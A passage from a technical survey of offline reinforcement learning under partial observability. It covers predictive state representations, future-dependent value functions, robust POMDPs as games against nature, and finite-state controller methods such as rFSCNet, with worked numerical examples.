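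A pessimistic learner can then use the maximum-likelihood construction of Uehara and Sun, with predictive state representations (PSRs) as the candidate models. If the operator chose actions using only recorded information, their action probabilities multiply every model's likelihood by the same factor and cancel when models are compared. The lower bound on value then holds for every policy, including policies that use the full history.

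Because the matrices are linear, the log need not contain every history. Two histories with different predictions determine a $2\times2$ matrix if the operator tried the relevant actions after both. If the two predictions are nearly equal, say 0.50 and 0.52, the estimated matrix is very sensitive to noise, and the lower bound for a policy that leads to a prediction of 0.8 will be low.

The lock shows that low rank is not sufficient. Its rank is at most 2 at every step, because only the correctness of the presses so far matters. But the future sequence that reveals this consists of all the remaining correct presses. A random operator completes that sequence about once in a thousand attempts from ten steps before the end, and about once in a million from the start. Either the PSR must have short informative futures, or the operator must have tried the long ones. The section on computing robust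 policies covers distributionally robust versions, which put an ambiguity set around the PSR itself.

### Evaluating a policy through its futures

P3O requires the current observation to reflect the hidden state. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, use later observations as well. Their future-dependent value function $g$ takes a stretch of the logged future $f_h$ as its input, and its average in each hidden state equals the policy's value there. Suppose that both the operator and the evaluated policy act on the current observation. Then $g$ satisfies

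$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(a_h\mid o_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid o_h)}\big(r_h+\gamma\,g(f_{h+1})\big)-g(f_h)\;\Big|\;\text{history}\right]=0 .$$

The history is the instrument, like the first reading in the regression example. Uehara and colleagues solve the equation with a minimax loss and prove that the estimate is accurate if the histories and futures contain enough information about the hidden state and if the function class is Bellman complete.

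This works for the two-route example if rewards count as part of the future. For the policy that always goes, a valid $g$ at $o$ is 2 when the operator went and succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The operator went half the time, so the average of $g$ is 1 in G and 0 in B, which is correct. The equation can separate the two cases because the first action is in the history. The estimate for $b$ followed by "go" is then the correct value, 0.2.

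Using the future can make $g$ very large. Multiplying the logged return by the ratios of all later action probabilities always gives a valid function, but its values can be as extreme as importance-sampling weights. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that a condition called outcome coverage keeps the function bounded. This condition concerns how well the operator's behaviour overlaps with the evaluated policy from the current step onward, whereas coverage conditions for MDPs concern only what happened before.

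Their second condition, belief coverage, requires the beliefs that follow from the logged histories to represent the mix of hidden states that the new policy would meet. Suppose every logged history puts the probability of severe illness at 0.45 or 0.55, and the new policy would face a group in which 90% are severely ill. The learner can combine the two kinds of history to match this share, but only with weights of $-3.5$ and $4.5$, which magnify sampling errors. When both kinds of coverage hold, Zhang and Jiang prove a guarantee for policies without memory that is polynomial in all the relevant quantities.

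Policies with memory are harder to evaluate than memoryless ones. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) proves that model-free evaluation of policies with memory is hard in several settings, which differ in whether the operator had a memory and whether one observation or several reveal the hidden state. A model-based method avoids some of this hardness. Similarly, the model-based method of Hong, Qi and Xu has a bound that, unlike P3O's, does not grow with the number of policies.

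*A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu, 2026) relaxes the coverage requirement by letting histories with similar beliefs substitute for each other. With two hidden states, a belief is one number between 0 and 1, so ten intervals of width 0.1 put every history's belief within 0.05 of an interval's midpoint. The analysis assumes that the relevant functions change gradually with the belief. This is natural for a memoryless policy, whose value after a history is the belief-weighted average of its values in the hidden states. In two case studies, one of them on future-dependent value functions with memory, the resulting error bounds avoid exponential growth with the horizon and the memory length. The analyst must still choose functions that vary smoothly with the belief, which the logged data do not contain.

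To use any of these estimates, a pessimistic learner would need a confidence region for every candidate policy, as P3O has for its bridge functions. Other evaluation work has the same limitation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (Miao, Qi and Zhang, 2022) estimates bridge functions step by step for continuous states, and *Breaking the Order Barrier* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues) studies how the error depends on the horizon and the number of observations and actions.

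### What the log can check

| Method | Result | What must reveal the hidden state | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear POMDP with instruments | Pessimistic policy | The current observation | The best policy's trajectory |
| P3O | Pessimistic policy, confounded log | The current observation and an earlier one | The best policy, through the weight function $q$ |
| Model-based bridge functions | Pessimistic policy, confounded log | The current observation, the history and a prior observation | The best policy |
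| PSR with a likelihood set | Pessimistic policy | Short future sequences | Predictions that span those the policy meets |
| Future-dependent values | Estimate for one policy | Futures and histories | Beliefs and outcomes |

Logged data can reveal some violations of these assumptions but cannot confirm that the assumptions hold. For each action, an analyst can tabulate the current reading against the earlier one and compute the table's rank. In the patient example the rank is 2, so the readings distinguish at least two hidden states. Another hidden difference that affects no reading would leave the rank unchanged.

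Extra values of the earlier observation provide another check on the assumptions. If the earlier reading had three levels instead of two, the bridge function for the treated would have to satisfy three equations with two unknowns. If no function came close to satisfying all three, even with much data, some assumption would be false. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since uninformative readings also fit perfectly. Judging whether the operator's action is independent of the current observation, given the hidden state, requires knowing how the operator decided, and the staff can say which measurements they looked at.

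So far, the case for pessimistic learning with these methods is mathematical. Lu and colleagues describe how sepsis treatment would fit their framework but report no experiments, and they compute a separate confidence region for each policy, which is impractical for large policy classes. Uehara and colleagues have released code for their evaluation method. The two newer results, from 2025 and 2026, are theorems about how much data evaluation needs, and neither compares a lower bound with the return of a deployed policy.

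## Robust POMDPs and what they let the environment do

A robust POMDP is a POMDP whose transition and observation probabilities are known only to lie in an ambiguity set. The analyst still lists the hidden states, actions, observations and rewards. A policy may use the whole history, and its value is its worst case over the set. If the set contains the true hidden-state model, this worst case is a lower bound on the policy's true value, as in a robust MDP. Unlike a robust MDP, a robust POMDP requires only the listed hidden states to be Markov, not the recorded observations.

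### The two-route example again

Suppose the analyst knows that "go" gives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, and that the agent cannot tell G from B. The analyst also knows that action $a$ leads to G with probability between 0.8 and 1, and action $b$ with probability between 0 and 0.2. The table compares the resulting lower bounds with those from the covering set, which put the ambiguity on the records alone.

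| Policy | True value | Covering set over records | Robust POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then go | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a$, then stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b$, then go | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $b$, then stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All the bounds hold, but under the robust POMDP the agent chooses $a$ and then "go", which earns 1.0 instead of 0.7. Unlike the covering set, a set over hidden-state transitions keeps the link between the first action and what follows.

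An analyst could derive narrower intervals than these from the log of 2,000 episodes. Applying 95% Hoeffding margins to the results of "go" after each first action gives a probability of reaching G of at least 0.955 for $a$ and at most 0.14 for $b$. The analyst must know the rewards in G and B to make this inference.

The set can cover uncertain sensors too. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can always rewrite uncertain observation probabilities as uncertain transitions by making the latest observation part of the hidden state. For example, "G with a green light" and "G with a red light" become two states.

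### Robust dynamic programming

In an ordinary POMDP, a planner can treat the belief as the state and work backwards. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, extends this to the worst case. Let $\mathcal P_{z,a}$ be the set of possible joint probabilities $p(z',o)$ for the next hidden state and observation after action $a$ in hidden state $z$. Suppose the planner already has a plan for the remaining steps after each observation $o$, and that $\alpha_o(z')$ is a lower bound on what this plan earns from $z'$. Taking $a$ first and then following these plans earns at least

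$$\alpha(z)=r(z,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P_{z,a}}\sum_{z',o}p(z',o)\,\alpha_o(z')$$

from hidden state $z$. If the agent's belief is $b$, the whole plan guarantees $\sum_z b(z)\,\alpha(z)$, and the robust value $V(b)$ is the largest such guarantee over all plans, including randomised ones.

Each plan's guarantee is a linear function of the belief, so the value function, which is the maximum over plans, is convex. Osogami proves this and uses it to design a value iteration that converges for infinite horizons. In an ordinary POMDP with a finite horizon, finitely many deterministic plans are enough, so the value function has finitely many linear pieces. In a robust POMDP, randomised plans can do strictly better in the worst case, and there are infinitely many of them.

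The formula takes the minimum separately for each hidden state and action, which is rectangularity at the hidden level. It also takes a new minimum at every step, so the environment may use different probabilities each time. If these assumptions don't hold, the recursion may give a bound that is lower than necessary.

### Why one belief is not enough

The belief update depends on the transition and observation probabilities, so a set of possible probabilities gives a set of possible beliefs. After $a$ in the two-route example, the probability of G can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Suppose a light at $o$ is green with probability 0.8 in G and 0.2 in B. After a green light the range narrows to between 0.94 and 1, and after a red one it widens to between 0.5 and 1.

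An agent cannot replace such a range of beliefs with a single member, because which member is worst depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the probability of state G is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the state is G or B. Always guessing G, or always guessing B, guarantees an expected reward of only 0.3, while guessing by a fair coin flip guarantees 0.5. If the agent knew the probability and guessed optimally, its expected reward would be lowest at 0.5, where both guesses are equally good. An agent that kept only this belief might therefore always guess G, which lowers its guarantee to 0.3. To keep the guarantee of 0.5, it has to remember its plan to flip a coin as well, or keep the whole range.

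Even the range may not be enough if the environment chooses its probabilities once, before the episode starts. The worst case is then an average over complete episodes, and a kernel that makes the current history very unlikely gives that history little weight in the average. It is enough to keep, for each candidate kernel, the belief under that kernel and the probability that it would have produced the history so far. This can be a very large object when there are infinitely many candidates. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) derives a sufficient statistic and dynamic programming equations for robust POMDPs, and discusses ways to reduce the computation.

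Other researchers simplify the problem by changing what is uncertain. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) describes one earlier method that defines robustness over fixed regions of beliefs and another that assumes a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities.

### Choices made once or at every step

The value of a robust POMDP depends on the ambiguity set and on when the environment's choices become fixed, what it observes before choosing, and whether it chooses before or after the agent. The last three factors come from treating the problem as a game against nature, as in robust MDPs.

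Bovy and colleagues call the first of these properties stickiness and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while the drift caused by wind changes over time. Some choices become fixed partway through, as in their example of a town that tries out different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, then settles on one.

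In a robust MDP with an $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty set, the value is the same whether the environment chooses the transition probabilities once or at every step. The agent needs no memory there, so the environment gains nothing by changing its choice. Bovy and colleagues prove that the two values can differ under partial observability, even when the set is rectangular.

In their example, the agent first sees one of two equally likely signals. It later chooses between two actions, called left and right here, without knowing which of them will pay. There are two unknown probabilities, $p$ and $q$, both between 0.1 and 0.9:

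- In one hidden state, left pays 200 with probability $p$, and otherwise right pays 100.
- In the other, right pays 200 with probability $q$, and otherwise left pays 100.

After the first signal, the hidden state has probability 0.9 of being the one that depends on $p$. After the second, it is always the one that depends on $q$.

If $p$ and $q$ are constant, the agent does best by choosing left with probability 1/3 after the first signal and 0.7 after the second. The first signal then contributes $31\tfrac23+5q$ to its expected reward, and the second contributes $35-5q$. The $q$ terms cancel, so its total expected reward is $66\tfrac23$ for any constant $p$ and $q$.

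If nature can choose again after the signal, it can set $q$ to 0.1 after the first signal and 0.9 after the second. The same policy then earns only $62\tfrac23$, so its bound of $66\tfrac23$ no longer holds. The most any policy can guarantee in this case is $65\tfrac12$.

A lower bound computed for probabilities that may change at every step stays valid if they turn out to be constant, because the environment could have chosen to keep them constant. The bound may then be lower than necessary. A bound computed for constant probabilities can be false if they change, so wrongly assuming constant probabilities is the more serious mistake.

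### What nature sees and who moves first

Nature can gain a large advantage by moving second. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, the value is 150 if nature commits to a probability before the agent acts, and 30 if it chooses after seeing the action. Both values arise in a game where one action wins 300 with probability $p$ and the other wins 300 with probability $1-p$, with nature choosing $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature moves first, the agent can flip a coin and win half the time. If nature moves second, it sets the chosen action's probability to 0.1. The first section's comparison of $s$-rectangular and $(s,a)$-rectangular sets involved the same difference in timing.

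Nature's information about the state also matters. Bovy and colleagues define robust POMDPs so that the agent and nature each have private observations and some shared ones. They prove that in tasks with a finite number of steps, the agent always has an optimal robust policy, and nature has a choice of probabilities against which that policy is also the best response. Whether this holds for discounted tasks without an end is still open.

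Grand-Clément distinguishes three levels of information that nature can have in robust MDPs whose kernel can change over time. Nature may choose the kernel after seeing the state and the action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. In the last case, nature's problem is much like a POMDP, because it has to choose based on a belief about the current state.

His example has two states and one action, with a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. The uncertainty set contains a kernel that always leads to the first state, one that always leads to the second, and every mixture of the two. By alternating between the first two kernels, nature can make the state change at every step, so the return is 0. If nature must keep one kernel throughout, the lowest possible return is about 5.0 with a discount factor of 0.9. The set is not rectangular, so nature can lower the return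 by changing the kernel even though the agent observes the state.

An analyst who does not know how the environment behaves can assume the strongest opponent, which chooses at every step with full knowledge of the state and the action. The resulting value is a lower bound on the value against any weaker opponent.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies this strongest version, in which the environment chooses at every step, for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets with finitely many corner points. It proves that these robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with limited information take turns. The translation between them preserves the whole distribution of returns up to a constant factor, so it also works for objectives that penalise risk. For discounted rewards, an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed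 value to any precision, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether that value exceeds a given threshold.

### Learning during the episode

If the environment keeps the same probabilities throughout, earlier outcomes help predict later ones. The small example from the first section shows how much this can matter. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, and Grand-Clément considers the case where $p$ is either 0 or 1.

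If nature can pick a new $p$ at every visit, the outcome of the first visit gives no information about the second. The agent can do no better than flip a coin each time, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. If $p$ is constant, the agent flips a coin once, sees which state it reaches, and then knows which action to repeat. This guarantees 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew $p$ from the start.

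The gain depends on which kernels the ambiguity set contains. If the set also included $p = 1/2$, both actions would always be equally good under that kernel, and the guarantee would return to 2.37 however much the agent remembered. An ambiguity set made by drawing an interval around an estimate often contains such uninformative kernels, but a short list of distinct possibilities may not.

A single, fixed choice by nature suits hidden variables that don't change, such as a patient's genotype or a machine's type. Letting nature choose again at every step gives bounds that are too low for such variables, as shown in the section on widening the ambiguity set. A robust POMDP can avoid this by including the variable in the hidden state, with transitions that never change it, or by requiring nature to choose only once.

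### Finite lists of models

Sometimes the uncertainty consists of a few competing models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird species. The models share states, actions and observations, but may differ in transitions, observation probabilities and rewards. One model is true throughout, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst result across the models is best.

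The paper turns this into a single POMDP by adding the number of the true model to the hidden state. That number never changes, and nature chooses only its initial probabilities. Once those probabilities are fixed, the agent is in an ordinary POMDP with a single belief over pairs of state and model. This is the same construction as in Ni and colleagues' account of offline learning, except that the prior over models is the worst one instead of a given one. The paper also shows that one can always rewrite the problem so that the models differ only in transitions and rewards, or only in observations and rewards.

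Suppose two experts disagree about the two-route example. One believes that $a$ leads to G and $b$ to B, and the other believes the reverse. For a single episode, the best guarantee is 0.7, which the agent gets by taking $b$ and then "stop". If the agent will face the same routes twice, it can use the first episode to find out which expert is right. In that episode it takes $a$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ otherwise, followed by "go" in either case. In the second episode it follows the best route. This guarantees a total of 1.68. If the routes could change between episodes, the best guaranteed total would be 1.4.

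For this reason, *Multi-Environment POMDPs* describes most existing robust POMDP algorithms as unsuitable or too conservative for such lists. These algorithms usually assume convex, rectangular sets and an environment that can choose again at each step. The rewards in the list also have to be on the same scale, since otherwise the worst case may reflect an expert's choice of units.

### Averages, moments and ambiguity

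*Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also starts from several credible models, but its agent learns a probability distribution over them and maximises the expected reward. The computed value is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound and, as with NEUBAY, can exceed the true return.

*Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (Saghafian, 2018) studies decisions where the transition model is ambiguous, for example when it is unclear how a worker's fit with a job will develop. According to Bovy and colleagues, nature is not purely adversarial in this formulation, so the resulting value need not be a lower bound. They also point out that Saghafian defines the problem with one unknown model fixed from the start but solves it as if the model could change at every step.

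*Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) treats the probabilities themselves as random. The ambiguity set limits the moments of their distribution, such as the mean. Suppose the chance of reaching G after $a$ varies between 0.8 and 1 from one episode to the next, but is at least 0.9 on average. Taking $a$ and then "go" now guarantees 0.9 instead of 0.8.

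Their agent also learns the realised probabilities at the end of each period, so it can apply Bayes' rule with them and again hold a single belief. An agent could plausibly learn these probabilities if an outside measurement, such as a weather report, reveals the conditions afterwards. But a clinician who sees only one patient's outcome never learns the probability behind it.

| Model | When the environment chooses | What the agent maximises |
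|---|---|---|
| Osogami | at every step | worst case |
| Suilen and colleagues | once | worst case |
| Nakao and colleagues | at every step, revealed afterwards | worst distribution |
| Saghafian | once, but solved as if at every step | not purely the worst case |
| *Multi-Environment POMDPs* | once | worst case over a list |
| *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* | once | average over a list |

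### The assumption one level down

A sceptic could reply that the robust POMDP only moves the problem to the list of hidden states. The guarantee requires that list to be correct, and if it merges two situations that differ, the original failure returns.

Suppose the agent can take route $a$ slowly or quickly. Going quickly earns an extra 0.1 but leads to a version of G in which "go" always fails. If the operator went quickly in 5% of the episodes on this route, an analyst who treats G as a single state will see "go" succeed there about 95% of the time. Since the route reaches G with probability at least 0.8, taking it quickly and then choosing "go" appears to guarantee 0.86, while taking it slowly appears to guarantee 0.76. The agent therefore goes quickly and earns only 0.1.

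The sceptic is right that some assumption of this kind always remains, but it can be much weaker than the original. The list needs to separate only the large differences, because the ambiguity set can cover the small ones. If the environment may choose at every step, the set for a listed state can include the behaviour of every situation the state might stand for. The recursion then gives a valid bound by the same argument as the covering condition for records. For example, if "go" succeeds with probability 1 in some versions of G and 0.9 in others, the guarantee for $a$ and then "go" falls from 0.8 to 0.72, which is still more than the 0.7 from $b$ and then "stop".

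Omitting a hidden state from the list can make the bound false. Listing two states that behave identically leaves the bound valid but makes the computation harder, so when in doubt it is safer to split a state. If the starting probabilities of the hidden states are uncertain, the analyst can let nature choose them from a set, as in the reduction for lists of models.

The change is worth making when people understand more of the mechanism than the data record. An engineer may know that a machine is one of two types, or that a charger is either behind the robot or not, even if no sensor reports which. The engineer can then list the hidden states, and measurements or test data can supply ranges for the probabilities.

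A robust POMDP is a poor choice when nobody can say what the record leaves out. If doctors acted on an impression they cannot describe, any list of hidden states is a guess, and it may be easier to defend a limit on how far that impression could have shifted their decisions. A good fit to the logged data does not confirm the list, since a model with too few hidden states can also fit well. When the missing variable is known and measurable, recording it is simpler.

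## Computing and learning robust policies under partial observability

No algorithm can find the best robust policy for every robust POMDP. But any policy gives a lower bound if we can compute its worst case, and that computation is tractable if the policy has a small, fixed memory.

### The limits of exact planning

Planning is already hard when the ambiguity set contains a single model and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Latha and colleagues start from this case in their work on reward objectives. Deciding whether a POMDP policy can earn a given expected reward in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a fast algorithm is very unlikely. The same question for a robust POMDP is at least as hard but still decidable, because it can be written as a statement about polynomials in real variables,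 and a general procedure can settle any such statement.

If rewards are undiscounted and the task has no time limit, the problem is undecidable. The proof turns a simple computer program into a POMDP that always shows the same observation. For two fixed numbers $a<b$, some policy reaches a target with probability above $b$ if the program halts, and no policy does so with probability above $a$ if it runs forever. Estimating the highest achievable probability with an error below half of $b-a$ would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

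Discounting makes approximation possible because late rewards add little to the return. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01, so an algorithm can solve the 66-step problem instead. But with 5 possible observations, that problem has more than $10^{46}$ observation sequences, and the policy needs action probabilities for each.

### Robust POMDPs as games

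Robust POMDPs and partially observable games are equivalent, as mentioned in the previous section, because each can be translated into the other. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, Latha and colleagues split each step into two moves: the agent picks an action, then nature picks a corner of the ambiguity set for that action. By randomising over the corners, nature can produce any distribution in the set. The first move earns no reward and each step now takes two moves, so a discount factor of 0.81 in the robust POMDP corresponds to 0.9 in the game. To turn a game into a robust POMDP, they make each of the opponent's positions a hidden state in which the agent has only one dummy action.

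*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of equivalence for ω-regular objectives, which are conditions on a whole infinite run, such as never entering a bad state or eventually reaching a target. Known results about games then settle many questions about robust POMDPs. In the table, nature sees the full state and the agent does not. EXPTIME-complete problems are solvable but need exponential time in the worst case.

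| What the agent must guarantee | Never enter a bad state | Reach a target |
|---|---|---|
| Success in every possible run | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Success with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Success with probability as close to 1 as desired | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Success with at least a given probability | undecidable | undecidable |

An algorithm can therefore decide whether a robot can be certain of avoiding a hazard, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it can do so with at least a given probability. If the agent also sees the state, the problems in the first three rows take linear time, and the problem in the last row is in NP ∩ coNP, so it may or may not have a fast algorithm. For robust MDPs with rewards, Latha and colleagues prove that planning is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which have no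 known polynomial-time algorithm.

Both papers assume $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and an input that lists every corner of each set. A set defined by probability intervals can have a huge number of corners. For example, if 20 next states each have a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, the set has 184,756 corners.

### Controllers with a finite memory

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. In each step, the current node $n$ and the observation determine the action probabilities $\delta(a\mid n,o)$ and the next node $\eta(n,o)$. Whoever evaluates the controller on a model can treat the pair of hidden state and memory node as one fully visible state. No decisions remain for the agent, and only nature still chooses. With costs $c$ in place of rewards, and $o_s$ for the observation in state $s$, the worst case solves

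$$V(s,n)=\sum_a\delta(a\mid n,o_s)\Big[c(s,a)+\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s',n')\Big],\qquad n'=\eta(n,o_s).$$

This is an ordinary robust dynamic programme, and it gives an upper bound on the cost. It lets nature choose different probabilities for the same hidden state at different memory nodes, so the bound may be higher than necessary if nature must use the same probabilities at every node.

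Finding a good controller is harder than evaluating one. Suilen and colleagues (2020) fix the number of memory nodes beforehand and write the search as a quadratic optimisation problem. The problem is not convex because the unknown action probabilities multiply the unknown values, so convex methods solve a convex approximation instead. A 2021 method, sequential convex programming (SCP), repeatedly solves such an approximation, built around the current solution. Adding memory nodes adds unknowns, and the search can settle on a worse local solution.

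### Pessimistic iterative planning

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses a recurrent neural network to find the memory structure. Its algorithm, rFSCNet, runs for up to 50 iterations.

1. Take one model from the ambiguity set, at first the one in the middle of the intervals.
2. Compute a quick approximate policy for that model. The default method, QMDP, scores actions as if the hidden state became visible after one step.
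3. Simulate 256 episodes of up to 200 steps with this policy, and record the histories and the chosen actions.
4. Train the network to predict the actions from the histories alone.
5. Group the network's internal states into at most nine clusters, which become the memory nodes of a controller.
6. Compute the controller's worst-case cost with the equation above, and keep the controller if it is the best so far.
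7. Solve a linear programme for a single model in the set that is especially bad for this controller, and return to step 2 with that model.

The guarantee comes from step 6 alone. If the network learns badly or the clustering loses information, the computed upper bound on the cost is high but still valid. Step 7 and the training are heuristic.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In Aircraft, the agent must avoid a collision with another plane, and the probabilities governing the pilot's responsiveness and the intruder's changes of direction are known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The other three are grid worlds in which the agent must avoid, evade or intercept other moving agents, and a move covers more than one cell with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Each action costs 1, and collisions or other bad outcomes cost 100.

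| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 13,552 | 10,225 | 4,261 | 4,802 |
| Observations | 37 | 6,968 | 2,202 | 2,062 |
| Best worst-case cost if the agent saw the state | 94.2 | 18.1 | 31.2 | 17.0 |
| rFSCNet, median of 20 runs | 103.3 | 18.5 | 37.6 | 56.2 |
| rFSCNet, best of 20 runs | 102.0 | 18.2 | 36.7 | 35.0 |

The third row is a lower bound on the cost of any policy. The median controller's cost is within 3% of this bound on Avoid, 10% on Aircraft and 21% on Evade, but more than three times the bound on Intercept. Part of each gap is unavoidable because the controller cannot see the state, and the rest comes from failing to find the best controller. The experiment cannot separate the two. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that QMDP is responsible for the gap on Intercept, since it assumes the state will become visible and therefore assigns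 no value to gathering information.

With three memory nodes, SCP reached 116.0 on Aircraft and 38.0 on Evade, and it did best of all on Intercept. With nine nodes, it reached 116.6 on Aircraft and 39.8 on Evade. SCP took 19 minutes on Aircraft with three nodes, while a more compute-intensive configuration of rFSCNet took almost three hours.

The evidence that training on worst-case models helps is mixed. In the main comparison, which used the same clustering as the table, rFSCNet beat every version trained on fixed or random models on Aircraft and Intercept. Some of those versions did better than rFSCNet on Evade, and one did slightly better on Avoid, where the rest did very poorly. With another clustering method, a version trained only on the middle model had a lower median cost than rFSCNet on both Avoid (18.8 against 20.2) and Evade (36.6 against 38.0).

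The loop is also not guaranteed to find the best controller. In the earlier guessing game, state G has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent always guesses G, nature sets the probability to 0.3. The best response to that model is to guess B, and nature then moves to 0.7. An agent that replaced its policy with the best response to the latest model would alternate forever and never find the coin flip, which guarantees 0.5. rFSCNet keeps training one network instead of replacing it, which may reduce this problem, but the policies it imitates are deterministic.

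On Aircraft, nine memory nodes give 121,968 pairs of state and node, so step 6 is a fully observed robust problem of that size, and a run solves up to 50 of them. Finding the best policy for the fully observed model requires solving one such problem with 13,552 states. Methods that plan over beliefs typically do not scale to models this large, according to Galesloot and colleagues. Partial observability therefore adds relatively little to the computation needed to check a controller, but it makes the best policy unattainable in general.

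### Solving for a list of models

When the possible models form a finite list, *Multi-Environment POMDPs* reduces the problem to one POMDP in which nature chooses only the initial probabilities of the models, as described in the previous section. Each plan then has one expected return per model, and solving a linear programme gives the best random mixture of plans.

In the earlier example of two experts and two episodes, the plan that tries $a$ first earns 2 in total if the first expert is right and 1.2 if the second is. The plan that tries $b$ first earns 1.2 and 2.4 in the same two cases. Randomising between the plans so that the expected total is the same in both cases gives the guarantee of 1.68.

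The linear programme is small here because only two plans matter. With 2 actions, 2 observations and 5 steps, there are $2^{31}$ deterministic plans, about two billion. A solver can avoid listing them by starting with a few plans and computing the initial probabilities that are worst for their best mixture. It then solves the ordinary POMDP for those probabilities and adds the resulting plan. It repeats these steps until the new plan does no better under those probabilities than the mixture guarantees, at which point the mixture is optimal. Because the solver keeps the old plans, it would find the coin flip in the guessing game. Each round still requires solving a POMDP, so the approach suits small models or approximate solutions.

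### How far a sensor may drift

All these methods need an ambiguity set, and its width is hard to justify, as the section on widening it showed. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with a fixed policy and an acceptable loss, and compute how much the observation probabilities can change without the policy exceeding that loss. An engineer can then judge whether the sensor might drift that far.

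Suppose that G and B are equally likely at $o$, and that a light is green with probability 0.8 in G and 0.2 in B. The policy chooses "go" on green, which gives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, and "stop" on red, which gives 0.5 in either state. Its expected reward is 0.65. If every observation probability may be off by up to $\delta$, then in the worst case green is rarer in G and more common in B, and the expected reward falls to $0.65-0.5\delta$. If a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, $\delta$ can be as large as 0.2. At $\delta=0.3$, the policy's worst-case reward is no better than that of always choosing "stop".

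Larger problems have no such formula, but the worst case can only get worse as $\delta$ grows, so the algorithm can test $\delta=0.5$, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the interval. Ten halvings give the answer to within 0.001. Each test requires computing the worst-case value of a finite-state controller.

If the drift may vary with the agent's history, that test takes polynomial time. If the drift must stay the same throughout, the best known bound on the time is exponential. Allowing the drift to vary always gives the smaller tolerance, so an engineer can safely use that tolerance when the drift is fixed.

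A rover example shows why the two differ. The rover can cross a patch of sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures size first and then texture, and both measurements can be wrong. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it correctly measured "large", a false reading of "smooth" leads it into the sand. If it wrongly measured "small", the same false reading leads it to go safely around. A constant drift toward "smooth" hurts in the first case and helps in the second, while a drift that depends on the history can hurt in both.

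Kraske and colleagues ran both versions, including on models with tens of thousands of states. Their proofs assume exact worst-case values, but the implementations approximate them. The analysis also assumes that observations that are impossible in the original model stay impossible, so it does not cover a sensor that starts producing new kinds of readings. It takes the list of states and the transition probabilities as correct, so it does not detect a missing hidden state.

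### Ambiguity sets over histories

An analyst who cannot list the hidden states can put the ambiguity set on the observed process instead. Huang, Liang and Yang (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, learn a robust policy this way from a log generated by one unknown model $\theta^*$. The policy has to work in every model near $\theta^*$. They consider two ambiguity sets of radius $\xi$ under a distance measure $D$, which is either total variation distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

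The first set limits the next observation after every history $h$ and action $a$:

$$D\big(T^{\theta}(\cdot\mid h,a),\,T^{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid h,a)\big)\le\xi .$$

The other limits the probabilities of whole observation sequences, for every sequence of actions:

$$D\big(P^{\theta}(\cdot\mid a_{1:H}),\,P^{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid a_{1:H})\big)\le\xi .$$

If the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, the next-observation set is an ordinary $(s,a)$-rectangular set. In general it is rectangular over histories, so a robust Bellman equation holds with histories in place of states. In the two-route example, with success and failure counted as observations, a total-variation radius of 0.1 guarantees 0.9 for $a$ followed by "go", because the history includes the first action.

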